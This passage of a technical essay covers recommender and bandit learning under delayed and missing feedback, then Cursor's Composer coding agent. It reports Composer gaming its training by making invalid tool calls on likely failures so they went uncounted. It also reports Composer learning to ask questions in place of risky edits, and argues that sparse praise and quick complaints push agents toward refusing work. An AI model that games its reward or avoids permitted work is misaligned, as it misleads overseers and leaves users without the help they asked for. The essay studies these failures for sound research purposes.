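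The gap widened when the catalogue kept changing. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) kept 60 shows available and replaced the oldest every day. Each show therefore left about when its first complete outcomes arrived, and the waiting method did no better than the next-day proxy. Forecasting had less than half the regret of either. But this advantage depended on the pattern learned from older shows. When the researchers replaced that pattern with an uninformative starting point, forecasting did about as badly as waiting.

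Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret. It equals the limit for a system that waits, multiplied by exp(−V), where V measures how much the early observations reduce uncertainty about a show's average outcome. In the simplified example, a week of data from very many listeners cuts the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.9, which makes the multiplier 0.6. If early behaviour did not help predict the final outcome, the multiplier would be 1, and the limit would be no lower than for a system that waits.

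Spotify then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. The control group used Maystre and colleagues' system, which waits for 60-day outcomes, and the treatment group used the forecasts.

| Change per recommendation shown | Recently released shows | All shows on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | nearly +30% | slightly fewer |
| Active days over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
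| Minutes over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The two systems displayed new shows about equally often, so the improvement came from choosing better ones and matching them to the right people. The live system ranked shows by their average forecast, without Thompson sampling or any other deliberate exploration, so the evidence for exploring comes only from the simulations.

### The surrogate index

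Spotify's target is a sum of daily observations, so by day 60 all of them are in and no forecast is needed. Other outcomes are not sums of the early data. For example, a platform may have only two weeks of clicks and visits to predict whether a change to its ranking will make people cancel their subscriptions next year. An early measurement used to predict a slow outcome is called a surrogate.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. Using older records that contain both the early measurements and the long-term outcome, they fit a model that predicts the outcome from those measurements and each person's background. They then apply the model to everyone in an experiment too recent to have final outcomes. The difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect.

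The estimate is correct under three conditions. Assignment to treatment must be random, at least among people with the same recorded background. The link between early measurements and the slow outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. And the action must affect the slow outcome only through the early measurements. In symbols, with W for the action, Y for the slow outcome, S for the early measurements and X for background, this last condition is

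W ⊥ Y | S, X

which means that for people with the same S and X, knowing whether they received the action tells an analyst nothing more about Y. Neither dataset can test this, because the old records lack W and the new experiment lacks Y.

Athey and colleagues checked the method on a Californian job-training programme that had nine years of results. They hid the later results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its first six quarters using data from three other sites. The estimate came close to the real long-term effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate made directly from the nine-year outcomes. The index is more precise because it leaves out changes in people's lives unrelated to the programme.

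*Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 study of discounts for newspaper subscribers, used an index to choose actions as well as to evaluate them. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing discounts based on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy.

### When harm leaves no early trace

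Suppose a video service finds that 80% of users who visit often in their first week are still subscribed after six months, compared with 50% of those who visit less. It tests a ranking that favours sensational videos, and the share of frequent visitors rises from 40% to 50%. But the videos also tire users over the following months, which lowers both groups' chance of staying subscribed by 10 percentage points.

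| | Old ranking | New ranking, predicted | New ranking, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent visitors in week one | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Frequent visitors who stay | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Infrequent visitors who stay | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| All users who stay | 62% | 65% | 55% |

The index predicts a gain of 3 points, but the service loses 7. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. A first-week question about regret could fix the prediction only if users already felt some regret by then and the old records included the same question.

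Training a recommender on such an index makes the problem worse, because the recommender learns to do whatever raises the predicted value. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform where activity on day seven has predicted lasting use. If the platform starts sending a notification every seven days, day-seven activity rises but stops being a reliable predictor of lasting use.

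Their paper came out of a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, many of whom doubted that the third condition holds for their products. A permanent change to a ranking keeps affecting users after the early measurements end, so those measurements usually don't capture its whole effect. The old records can also mislead. People with plenty of free time visit often this week and are likely to still be around next year, so a model may attribute to the visits an effect that comes from the free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this kind of error can exaggerate long-term benefits even when the early measurements capture the action's whole effect.

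### How often the long run reverses the short run

Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix. Sigerson and colleagues report that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. They also report that elaborate indices often do little better than the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the same metric.

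The exceptions mostly involve content quality. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, so a system learning from watch time would have undone the change at that point. Within three months, watch time had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

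Two months may also be too short to reveal a reversal like Facebook's. Because platforms usually stop experiments with bad early results, they have few long-term results for changes that start badly and turn out well. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least a few long experiments to check any surrogate, and acknowledge that there is little public evidence on how effects develop over time.

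### Asking users directly

Return visits show that people have a habit but not whether they are glad of it, so some platforms ask them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video recommender that learns from questionnaire answers. In a live test on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, it raised both watch time and the satisfaction users reported in questionnaires. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports further gains on the same kind of system from correcting bias in the satisfaction labels.

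Both tests ran for seven days and measured retention over a week. YouTube's change would have looked like a failure at that point, so these results are weak evidence about satisfaction over months.

A survey sent to a random sample doesn't depend on users volunteering complaints or thanks, but uneven response rates can still bias it. If satisfied people answer twice as often as dissatisfied ones, a service that satisfies half its users appears to satisfy two-thirds. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a research platform that surveys news readers partly because many of them leave few other signals. Its team asks one question per topic to keep surveys short and is considering whether to pay people to finish them. The team also found little or no published research on how long a change takes to affect users' experience, so it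 is unclear when to survey them.

Unprompted reports are even rarer. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a platform that wanted to stop recommending outdated items but received too few user complaints about them to judge any single experiment. Each week for four weeks, the team instead rated a sample of the items whose exposure had changed. It also tuned its filters so that they did not reduce engagement. It then switched the filters off for one group of users for two months. Users who kept the filters dismissed 0.16% fewer items than that group, and their positive engagement was 0.26% higher (with a margin of error of 0.18 points).

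## Bandit theory: what can be learned when good and bad results arrive at different speeds

Advertisers and streaming services can correct for late reports because they eventually see the complete outcomes of older cases. Bandit theory also covers situations where some outcomes never arrive, and it gives limits on what any learner can do in those situations.

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an arm and earns a reward, without knowing any arm's success rate. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The learner's regret, which Spotify's researchers counted in return days, is here the expected number of successes lost by not always choosing the best arm. If the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and another succeeds 50% of the time, each use of the worse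 arm adds the gap between them, 0.3, to the regret. Regret soon grows very slowly if the learner finds the best arm, but it grows in proportion to T if the learner settles on a worse one.

In the setting of Lancewicki and colleagues, each choice of an arm draws a reward and a delay together, so the delay can depend on the reward. The delay can also be infinite, so the report may never arrive. Each report that arrives includes the arm and the reward but not the round it came from. Regret is calculated from real outcomes, including those never reported.

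If delays don't depend on outcomes, missing reports mostly slow the learner down. Suppose each report has a 10% chance of arriving immediately and is otherwise lost. The regret bound is then about ten times the bound for complete reporting, but a standard method still finds the best arm.

### How an average of reports picks the wrong arm

Lancewicki and colleagues ran an experiment with three arms over 60,000 rounds. Reports of the best arm's successes and the other arms' failures took 5,000 rounds to arrive. All other reports came immediately, so for the first 5,000 rounds the learner saw only failures from the best arm and only successes from the others.

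The experiment tested two standard learners that average whatever reports have arrived. Successive elimination tries the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm that looks worse than another by more than chance would explain. In this test, it dropped the best arm. The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, always picks the arm with the highest plausible success rate. It favoured the worse arms early and never made up the loss, even though every delay was finite.

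### Two estimates that bracket the truth

The researchers' own method keeps track of how often it has tried each arm as well as what came back. For an arm with m tries, n reports and a total reported reward of G, it computes two estimates:

silence counted as success: (G + m − n) / m

silence counted as failure: G / m

The arm's actual success rate over those m tries must lie between the two. In the invented example below, arm A succeeds 80% of the time, and its successes arrive late. Arm B succeeds 50% of the time, and its failures arrive late.

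| Arm and tries | Good reports | Bad reports | Average of reports | Silence as failure | Silence as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| B, 2,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 80% | 50% | 87.5% |
| A, 10,000 | 7,600 | 2,000 | 79% | 76% | 80% |
| B, 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,600 | 52% | 50% | 54% |

The method widens each range by a margin for chance, √(2 ln T / m), which for T = 60,000 is about 10 percentage points after 2,000 tries and 5 after 10,000. It drops an arm only if the top of its range falls below the bottom of another's. After 2,000 tries each, the average of reports favours the wrong arm by 20 points, but the ranges overlap, so the method keeps both. After 10,000 tries each, B's range ends at 59% and A's starts at 71%, so the method drops B.

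Lancewicki and colleagues prove that the regret of this method is at most

Σ 1166 ln T / Δᵢ + 4 ln K × (D + D*)

The sum runs over the worse arms, and Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. This part would be there even without delay. Telling arm i from the best arm takes a number of tries proportional to 1/Δᵢ², and each try of arm i loses Δᵢ in reward on average, so the total loss from arm i is proportional to 1/Δᵢ.

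The rest comes from waiting for outcomes to be reported. D is the number of rounds the slowest of the worse arms takes to have a share 1 − Δᵢ/4 of its outcomes reported. D* is the same wait for the best arm, with the smallest gap in place of Δᵢ. With a gap of 0.2, the required share is 95%. If more than 5% of either arm's outcomes are never reported, the wait is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The number of arms matters little because the method tries them in turn and waits for all of them at the same time.

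The theorem shows how regret grows, but its constants are too large to predict actual losses. With a gap of 0.2 and 60,000 rounds, a single worse arm adds about 64,000 to the bound, more than the number of rounds. Lancewicki and colleagues also prove that some loss from waiting is unavoidable. With two arms and a gap of 0.2, they construct cases where any learner loses at least a tenth of a success for each round it takes for 60% of the reports to arrive.

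### When the better arm's successes stay hidden

The D* term is a serious limitation if users rarely confirm the best arm's successes. Lancewicki and colleagues mention a version of UCB that avoids this term, but its regret from delays adds up over all the worse arms. They left open whether a learner could avoid both problems. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) proves that one can, though with larger constants and an extra logarithmic factor.

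Han also constructs an example on which the earlier methods fail. In its smallest version, the better arm succeeds half the time, but only its failures are ever reported, and they are reported immediately. The worse arm succeeds 48.4% of the time, and all its reports arrive after 262,144 rounds, a quarter of the way through a run of about a million.

Phased successive elimination, an earlier method, was designed for arms that produce few reports. It keeps trying each arm until it has enough reports, 888 per arm in this case, before comparing the averages. The better arm's average is 0% and the worse arm's is about 48%, each with a margin of 18 points. The learner therefore discards the better arm, with a probability above 99.99% by Han's bound.

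The method with two estimates avoids that mistake but never chooses between the arms, trying both equally until the run ends. Counting silence as failure gives the better arm a success rate of 0%, so the bottom of its range never rises above the top of the other arm's. In Han's simulations of 24 settings where only the best arm's failures were reported, ordinary and phased elimination discarded the best arm in all 768 runs. Both did worse than choosing every arm equally often.

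### Why silence can safely count as success

For outcomes that are either successes or failures, the estimate that counts silence as success has a simpler form. If F is the number of reported failures, then G = n − F, and the estimate becomes

1 − F / m

The formula no longer includes reported successes, so it makes no difference whether anyone reports them. Once all of an arm's failures have been reported, the estimate equals the arm's actual success rate over its tries. In Han's example, the estimate is about 50% for the better arm and, after the long delay, about 48.4% for the worse one.

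Missing reports of failures can only make the estimate too high. This is harmless for the best arm, because an estimate that is too high keeps the learner using it. Han's learner therefore needs no reports at all from the best arm, but it does need reports of the worse arms' failures to identify those arms as worse.

The learner, called Balanced Historical Optimism, scores each arm as this estimate plus a margin for chance, and records the lowest score each arm has had. It picks the least-tried arm among those whose scores are close to the highest. An arm whose score is too far below the highest can become eligible again if the leader's score drops.

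Slow failure reports can still make a learner choose the worse arm too often. In the example above, the worse arm's pending outcomes count as successes for 262,144 rounds, and Han's proof implies that the learner will almost certainly choose the better arm in fewer than 9% of rounds. Han describes two other learners whose losses grow more slowly as the delay lengthens, but the proof only guarantees that they do better when the delay exceeds 8 billion rounds.

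Han also tested the main learner on the more practical task of finding the most accurate of four models that recognise handwritten digits. The simulation reported every error immediately but confirmed the best model's correct answers either 5% of the time or never. At 5%, the best model's average settles at 66%, lower than the averages of the two weakest models, although by the odds formula its real accuracy is about 97.5%.

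After 65,536 rounds, Han's learner had 19% of the regret of choosing the models equally often, compared with 31–32% for a UCB method that averages reports. When the second-best model's correct answers were hidden too, Han's learner made the same choices as before, but the UCB method's regret rose to 133–168% of that baseline. In tests of 16,384 rounds where the averages were accurate in the long run, this protection wasn't needed and Han's learner did worse, with 39–41% of the regret of equal choice compared with 6–15% for the UCB method.

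### Failures that are never reported

Counting silence as success goes wrong when the worse arm's failures stay hidden. Suppose the best arm succeeds 75% of the time and all its outcomes are reported. Another arm succeeds 50% of the time, and 30% of its outcomes are failures that nobody reports. Counting silence as success puts the worse arm at 80%, so the learner prefers it. A plain average of the reported outcomes puts it at 50 out of 70, or 71%, which ranks the arms correctly. Han shows that, when only the worse arm's failures are hidden, the plain average can still rank the arms correctly with more hidden failures than counting silence as success can. The best way to treat silence therefore depends on which outcomes go unreported, which may be impossible to tell from the reports alone.

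Han's learner still finds the best arm eventually if hidden failures make up a smaller share of a worse arm's outcomes than the gap. But hidden failures shrink the visible difference between the arms, and the number of tries needed rises with the inverse square of that difference. The learner needs about four times as many tries when the hidden share is half the gap, and about 100 times as many when it is nine-tenths of the gap. Han proves that no learner can avoid this inverse-square growth in the worst case.

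Learning can become impossible when the hidden share equals the gap. The table shows two worlds from Han's proof, with two arms and a gap of 12.5 points.

| | Reported successes | Reported failures | Never reported | True success rate, world 1 | True success rate, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Arm B | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 62.5% |

In world 1, arm A's unreported outcomes are all successes and arm B's are all failures. In world 2, the reverse is true. The reports are the same in both worlds, so no analysis of them can show which arm is better. For any learner, there is at least one world where, on average, it chooses the worse arm at least half the time and loses at least one success every 16 rounds for as long as it runs.

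Lancewicki and colleagues used a similar pair of worlds to prove that delayed reports hurt a learner's performance, but their worlds can be told apart once the slow reports arrive. Han's worlds can never be told apart from reports alone, though a small amount of outside evidence might be enough to distinguish them. In this extreme case, checking what happened to one user who didn't report would be enough, because all of an arm's unreported outcomes are alike.

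A learner can sometimes choose correctly even when its success rate can't be measured. In another of Han's examples, one arm succeeds half the time and reports at once, while the other never produces a report and may succeed either 75% of the time or always. In both cases Han's learner correctly comes to prefer the arm that never reports, but nobody could work out that arm's success rate from the data. A developer in this position might have a good system but be unable to measure how well it performs.

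### What knowledge of the delays adds

Some work avoids these limits by assuming more about the delays. Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, study the advertisers' problem, in which a failure never produces a report. They note that an arm that always succeeds but whose successes are never reported produces the same data as one that always fails. They rule this out by assuming a limit on how slowly reports arrive, for example that at most 10% are still missing after 100 rounds and at most 1% after 10,000. Their learner counts a missing report as a failure until the report arrives, but raises each arm's upper bound to allow for purchases still to come. This keeps a good arm with slow buyers from looking bad early on.

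Waiting is more informative if the delay is itself the outcome, but learning still takes longer when good results arrive late. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sending data through a network, where a learner wants the route with the shortest travel time. If a packet hasn't arrived after 50 milliseconds, the learner can already rule out a shorter time for that trip. Results from the best route arrive first, so the extra regret depends on the shortest average delay. If the aim is instead to keep readers on a web page as long as possible, results from the best page arrive last. With fixed delays, the learner can't tell the best two pages apart until readers start leaving the second-best one, and the extra regret depends on that page's longer delay.

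### The hot stove effect

A learner can become too pessimistic even when every report is immediate and accurate. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the name of this effect to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that jumps on a hot stove won't do it again, but won't jump on a cold stove either.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explain how learning from experience can make people and organisations look averse to risk. Those who have good luck with a poor option will try it again and discover the mistake, but those who have bad luck with a good option stop trying it and never collect the evidence that would correct their first impression. This biases them against new options and against risky ones, whose early results vary more.

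The bias can arise even if the learner never drops the option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which rewards vary around a true average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the first two tries average +1, the ten new results dilute them, and the expected overall average falls to about +0.17. If they average −1, the single new result dilutes them much less, and the expected overall average is −0.67. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative one. The bias disappears as the number of tries grows, but a learner that tries the option less after bad early results may never make that many.

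The effect is much stronger when complaints arrive quickly and thanks arrive slowly. The system in the earlier example succeeds on 90% of its tasks, but after one day users have reported 1.6% of the good outcomes and 57% of the bad ones. If a learner tries this system on ten tasks and drops it when bad reports outnumber good ones a day later, it will drop the system about 40% of the time. With complete reports, it would do so about once in 7,000 such trials. Thanks that arrive later could reverse the decision, but only if the learner keeps counting reports about options it has dropped.

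Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because the learner gives unlucky options more chances. But the learner also spends longer on options that really are bad.

### From separate arms to a language model

The impossibility result applies to any kind of learner. If two worlds produce the same data, a large language model can't tell them apart any better than a simple counting rule can. But developers usually have more data than a bandit learner does. They can read the conversation to see which answer a report refers to and when the user received it, and they can check some outcomes themselves. They also know how many answers the system gave, so they can calculate both estimates that bracket the truth for any type of answer they can define.

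The hot stove effect should also occur wherever a model trains on feedback about its own answers. If training wrongly makes a type of answer rarer, users see it less often and send fewer reports that could correct the mistake. A bandit learner's margins for chance make it return to options it has tried too little, but this kind of training usually has no equivalent. Randomness in the model's answers provides some exploration, but it shrinks as the model becomes more certain.

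The regret guarantees are harder to transfer because they assume that each arm's success rate stays the same, whereas users change what they ask for and how they react as a product changes. The bandit methods also treat the arms as separate, so a report about one doesn't change the estimates for the others, but a language model uses the same weights for all its answers. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that when models were trained on problems with automatically checked answers, learning to solve some problems made them worse at others. Average accuracy rose, but the models could solve fewer of the problems when given 256 attempts at each. Most of the training signal came from problems the models already solved often, because they were learning from their own attempts.

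Han's learner counts silence as success when choosing what to try next, and lowers its estimate as failures come in. A developer who used the same assumption to label training data would instead reward every answer that had drawn no complaint by the cut-off, even if the answer was bad.

Penalising one answer in a language model also changes the probability of others. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) separated the effects of rewarding correct answers from those of penalising wrong ones. Training only on rewards made the model more accurate on its first attempt but reduced the variety of its answers. Training only on penalties moved probability from wrong answers to others that were already likely, and improved results whether the model had one attempt or many. Those penalties were accurate because a program had checked every answer. If a deployed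 assistant learned mainly from early complaints, probability would move in the same way, and some might go to refusals or clarifying questions that were already likely and that users seldom report as failures.

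## Cursor's coding agent: a model that learned to avoid edits

A coding agent rewarded mainly for how its code turns out can score better by writing less of it, because users can't complain about code that was never written. Cursor ran into this problem while training Composer on live use. Jackson and colleagues described it in March 2026, along with a related failure involving broken commands.

### Training on real users

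Composer does most of its learning in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes simulations of real coding sessions in which the model tries each task several times and training reinforces the better solutions. Because programmers are harder to simulate than their computers, Cursor also trains the model on real users' reactions, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning. Each cycle of training, testing and deployment takes five hours and draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

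Live use provides fewer responses to compare in training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model might attempt one task 16 or 128 times in a simulation. A real user makes a request once and sees one response, so if Composer asks a question instead of editing the code, nobody finds out whether the edit would have worked.

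Jackson and colleagues report three improvements to Composer 1.5, measured in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time by 10.3%. The researchers don't give the number of users, the margins of error or how long an edit had to survive.

The first two measures could also improve if a model avoided difficult work. Suppose an agent makes 80 routine edits, of which 95% survive, and 20 risky ones, of which half survive. If it stops making the risky edits, the survival rate rises from 86% to 95%, but users get 76 lasting edits instead of 86. To rule this out, a developer also has to track how often the agent makes edits.

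### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are fixed-format requests to other software. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, which seems reasonable if such calls are random faults. But Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it.

A discarded example can't reinforce anything directly, so the habit probably grew because training made the other attempts less likely. On a hard task, most attempts with valid calls failed and received a low reward, which discouraged them. Attempts with a broken call received no reward at all, so their share could grow.

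Discarding tasks with broken calls would also have made the model look better. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of 80 easy tasks and 20% of 20 hard ones, for a true success rate of 76%. If every hard task contains a broken call, the developer discards all 20 and measures 90%, even though the agent has not completed any more tasks.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting the broken calls as failures. Developers face a similar choice in simulated training when an attempt runs past the maximum length. Some discard such attempts, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites work by Du and colleagues in which discarding them made the model's outputs grow too quickly. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them and kept them.

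### Questions instead of edits

The second failure was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question contained no code to penalise, so Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. A well-designed reward would encourage questions up to a point and then favour editing again. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in their reward function meant that "the incentive never reverses", and that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not stepped in. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

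Cursor has not published the quirk, the original formula or the new one. For example, a reward that deducts points for bad edits and never awards any for good ones would behave this way. Even an edit with a 99% chance of success would then score worse on average than a question. This is only a guess about Composer's reward. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, would not discuss the reward beyond saying that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad".

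Late reports probably had little to do with the decline. Cursor blames its reward function, and most of its feedback arrives within an hour, well inside the five-hour cycle. The case is good evidence that a model can drift towards inaction when inaction isn't penalized, but it doesn't measure any effect of late reports.

Cursor now tests for errors in both directions. One set of tests uses ambiguous requests, and another uses questions that Composer should answer without touching the code. The company also watches for new habits during simulated training and sometimes adds a reward to counter them. At one point Composer stopped using any tool except the terminal.

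### The break-even point

An agent whose reward treats successes and failures equally can still learn to hold back if users report them unequally. The calculation that shows this starts from one Cursor published for Tab, its autocomplete model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and can also show no suggestion.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the example of a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

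0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor chose that threshold for the example, and could raise or lower it by changing the two rewards. The reward it actually uses also takes account of the length of the suggestion, among other things.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, users accepted about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw far fewer unwanted ones, so making fewer suggestions was an improvement here. Tab also has nearly complete feedback, because the editor can record within moments whether the user accepted a suggestion.

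Most agents have less complete feedback. Suppose that a reported good outcome earns +1, a reported bad one earns −1, and both silence and inaction earn 0. As before, g and h are the shares of good and bad outcomes that users have reported by the cut-off. The expected reward for acting is

p × g − (1 − p) × h

Acting therefore pays only if

p > h / (g + h)

If every outcome is reported, g and h are both 1 and the threshold is 50%. The table applies the formula to the system in the opening example, whose users complain quickly and confirm successes slowly or not at all.

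| Cut-off | Good outcomes reported | Bad outcomes reported | Success rate needed for acting to pay | Average reward for an action that succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6% | 57% | 97% | −0.04 |
| 30 days | 32% | 90% | 74% | +0.19 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 90% | 64% | +0.36 |
| Complete reports | 100% | 100% | 50% | +0.80 |

At the one-day cut-off, an action that works nine times in ten earns less reward on average than doing nothing. Dropping the pending outcomes instead of giving them a reward of 0 would not change the thresholds, because only the reported outcomes decide whether the average is above or below zero. If good outcomes took one day on average to be reported and bad ones took 30, the threshold at one day would be about 9%, and the agent would learn to take actions that usually fail.

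A developer who knows g and h can restore the 50% threshold by dividing each reward by the chance that the outcome gets reported. At one day, a reported success would count for 61 and a reported failure for 1.8. Training would depend heavily on a few thank-yous, which is a problem for a method that already needs large batches because its signal is noisy.

The developer could also penalize the agent for inaction. With a one-day cut-off, a penalty of (h − g) / 2, or 0.28, also restores the 50% threshold. The same 0.28 penalty would put the threshold at 51% with a 30-day cut-off, so in this example the penalty doesn't have to be very precise. But if reports became complete and the developer kept the penalty, the threshold would fall to 36% and the agent would act too readily.

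Data from another coding assistant suggest that g can be very small in practice. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) collected about 125,000 sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model judged from each reply whether the engineer approved of the assistant's previous response, and classed 76.6% of replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. When the assistant did what they asked, engineers usually just moved on to the next request.

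With rewards of +1, −1 and 0 for these replies, the assistant would average −0.165 per response, so it would score higher by declining to work. Yet if every neutral reply followed a success, the assistant was succeeding about 80% of the time. On that assumption, engineers voiced approval of 4% of the successes and objected to all of the failures, so the assistant would need to succeed 96% of the time to average zero. Some neutral replies must have followed mistakes that nobody had noticed yet, so the real success rate was probably lower. The judge was also instructed to choose neutral when in doubt, so some approval was recorded as neutral.

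### Longer jobs and slower feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Cursor's agents take on longer background jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Having to accept or reject that result may also make users less likely to stay silent, which would bring g and h closer together.

But long jobs could also create the outcome-dependent delay that Composer has mostly avoided so far. A user can stop an agent that is obviously going wrong after a few minutes, while a success can't be confirmed until the work is done. Suppose jobs start at a steady rate over a five-hour cycle, and bad results become clear after one hour and good ones after four. By the end of the cycle, the developer has reports on 80% of the bad outcomes and 20% of the good ones, so the break-even point is 80%. Carrying the late results over to the next cycle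 would correct this, but they would come from an older version of the model.

Cassano says in the Sequoia Capital interview that Cursor was shortening its update cycle to make training more stable, and would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew longer. Long tasks also make it harder to tell which of an agent's many steps caused a good or bad result.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a partial solution to this second problem. In a run with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next output. Cursor then trains the model, for that step only, to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This gives the model specific feedback on a mistake that a user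 might never see or mention.

To compare versions of the software around its models, Cursor uses a slower measure called Keep Rate, the share of an agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. If the company waits the full interval in every case, it learns about kept and deleted code at the same time, and no one has to send a report. Keep Rate still doesn't capture bugs discovered later or edits the agent should have made but didn't.

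More recent announcements contain little about the live training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) presents a larger model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some from developers' interactions with agents. The announcement describes reinforcement learning on specially built problems with checkable solutions but does not mention real-time training. For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor gave more weight to problems that take many hours. The editor became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

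### How other developers treat silence

Developers of other coding tools have found several ways to learn from users who don't comment. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's approach that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds. If a programmer spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it, the system would presumably wrongly record a rejection, so the method may teach a model to prefer suggestions that are quick to read.

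*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system that trains an autocomplete model on the code programmers eventually leave in place, rather than on whether they approve its suggestions. When the software makes a suggestion, it records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks what fills the gap until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. Another model trims the result to the length of a sensible suggestion.

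The training target is the finished code, so the model can learn from suggestions that the programmer accepted, corrected or ignored. In live use, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method assumes that the finished code is correct, so it would also teach the model any mistakes that programmers hadn't found by the time they moved on.

The Qwen Team also uses neutral replies. Its preferred method makes responses that engineers approved of more likely and responses they rejected less likely, relative to the model's starting point. It also trains the model to imitate responses that drew neutral replies, treating those replies as mild approval. Compared with ordinary training that imitated every response equally, the method raised the share of problems solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal test.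 Solving these problems requires working edits, so the many negative replies evidently had not made the model reluctant to write code.

The team also tried a simpler method that imitated every response but gave less weight to the rejected ones. The average score across three tests was 41.8% at full weight, 44.4% at a weight of 0.8, 35.1% at 0.5 and 37.2% when rejected responses were excluded. Excluding them did not improve the score, and the team's explanation is that rejected responses still contain a lot of useful code. Half weight unexpectedly did worse than zero weight, which suggests that chance accounts for some of the differences.

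## Satisfied users who say nothing: estimating quality from sparse ratings

Most people who use a chat assistant never rate its answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 200 of some 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%. If the few who rate are mostly people with a complaint, a good system will look bad, and collecting ratings for longer won't help because the satisfied users still won't rate.

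The gap between a system's apparent and true success rates can be very large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco, May 2026) cites a deployed system with a 34% success rate according to its ratings and a true rate of 83%. The observed odds of success are 0.34 / 0.66, or 0.52, and the true odds are 0.83 / 0.17, or 4.9. The simple odds formula divides the true odds by the observed odds, which implies that users were about 9.5 times as likely to report a bad outcome as a good one. If they rated 1% of the good answers, for example, they rated about 9.5% of the bad ones.

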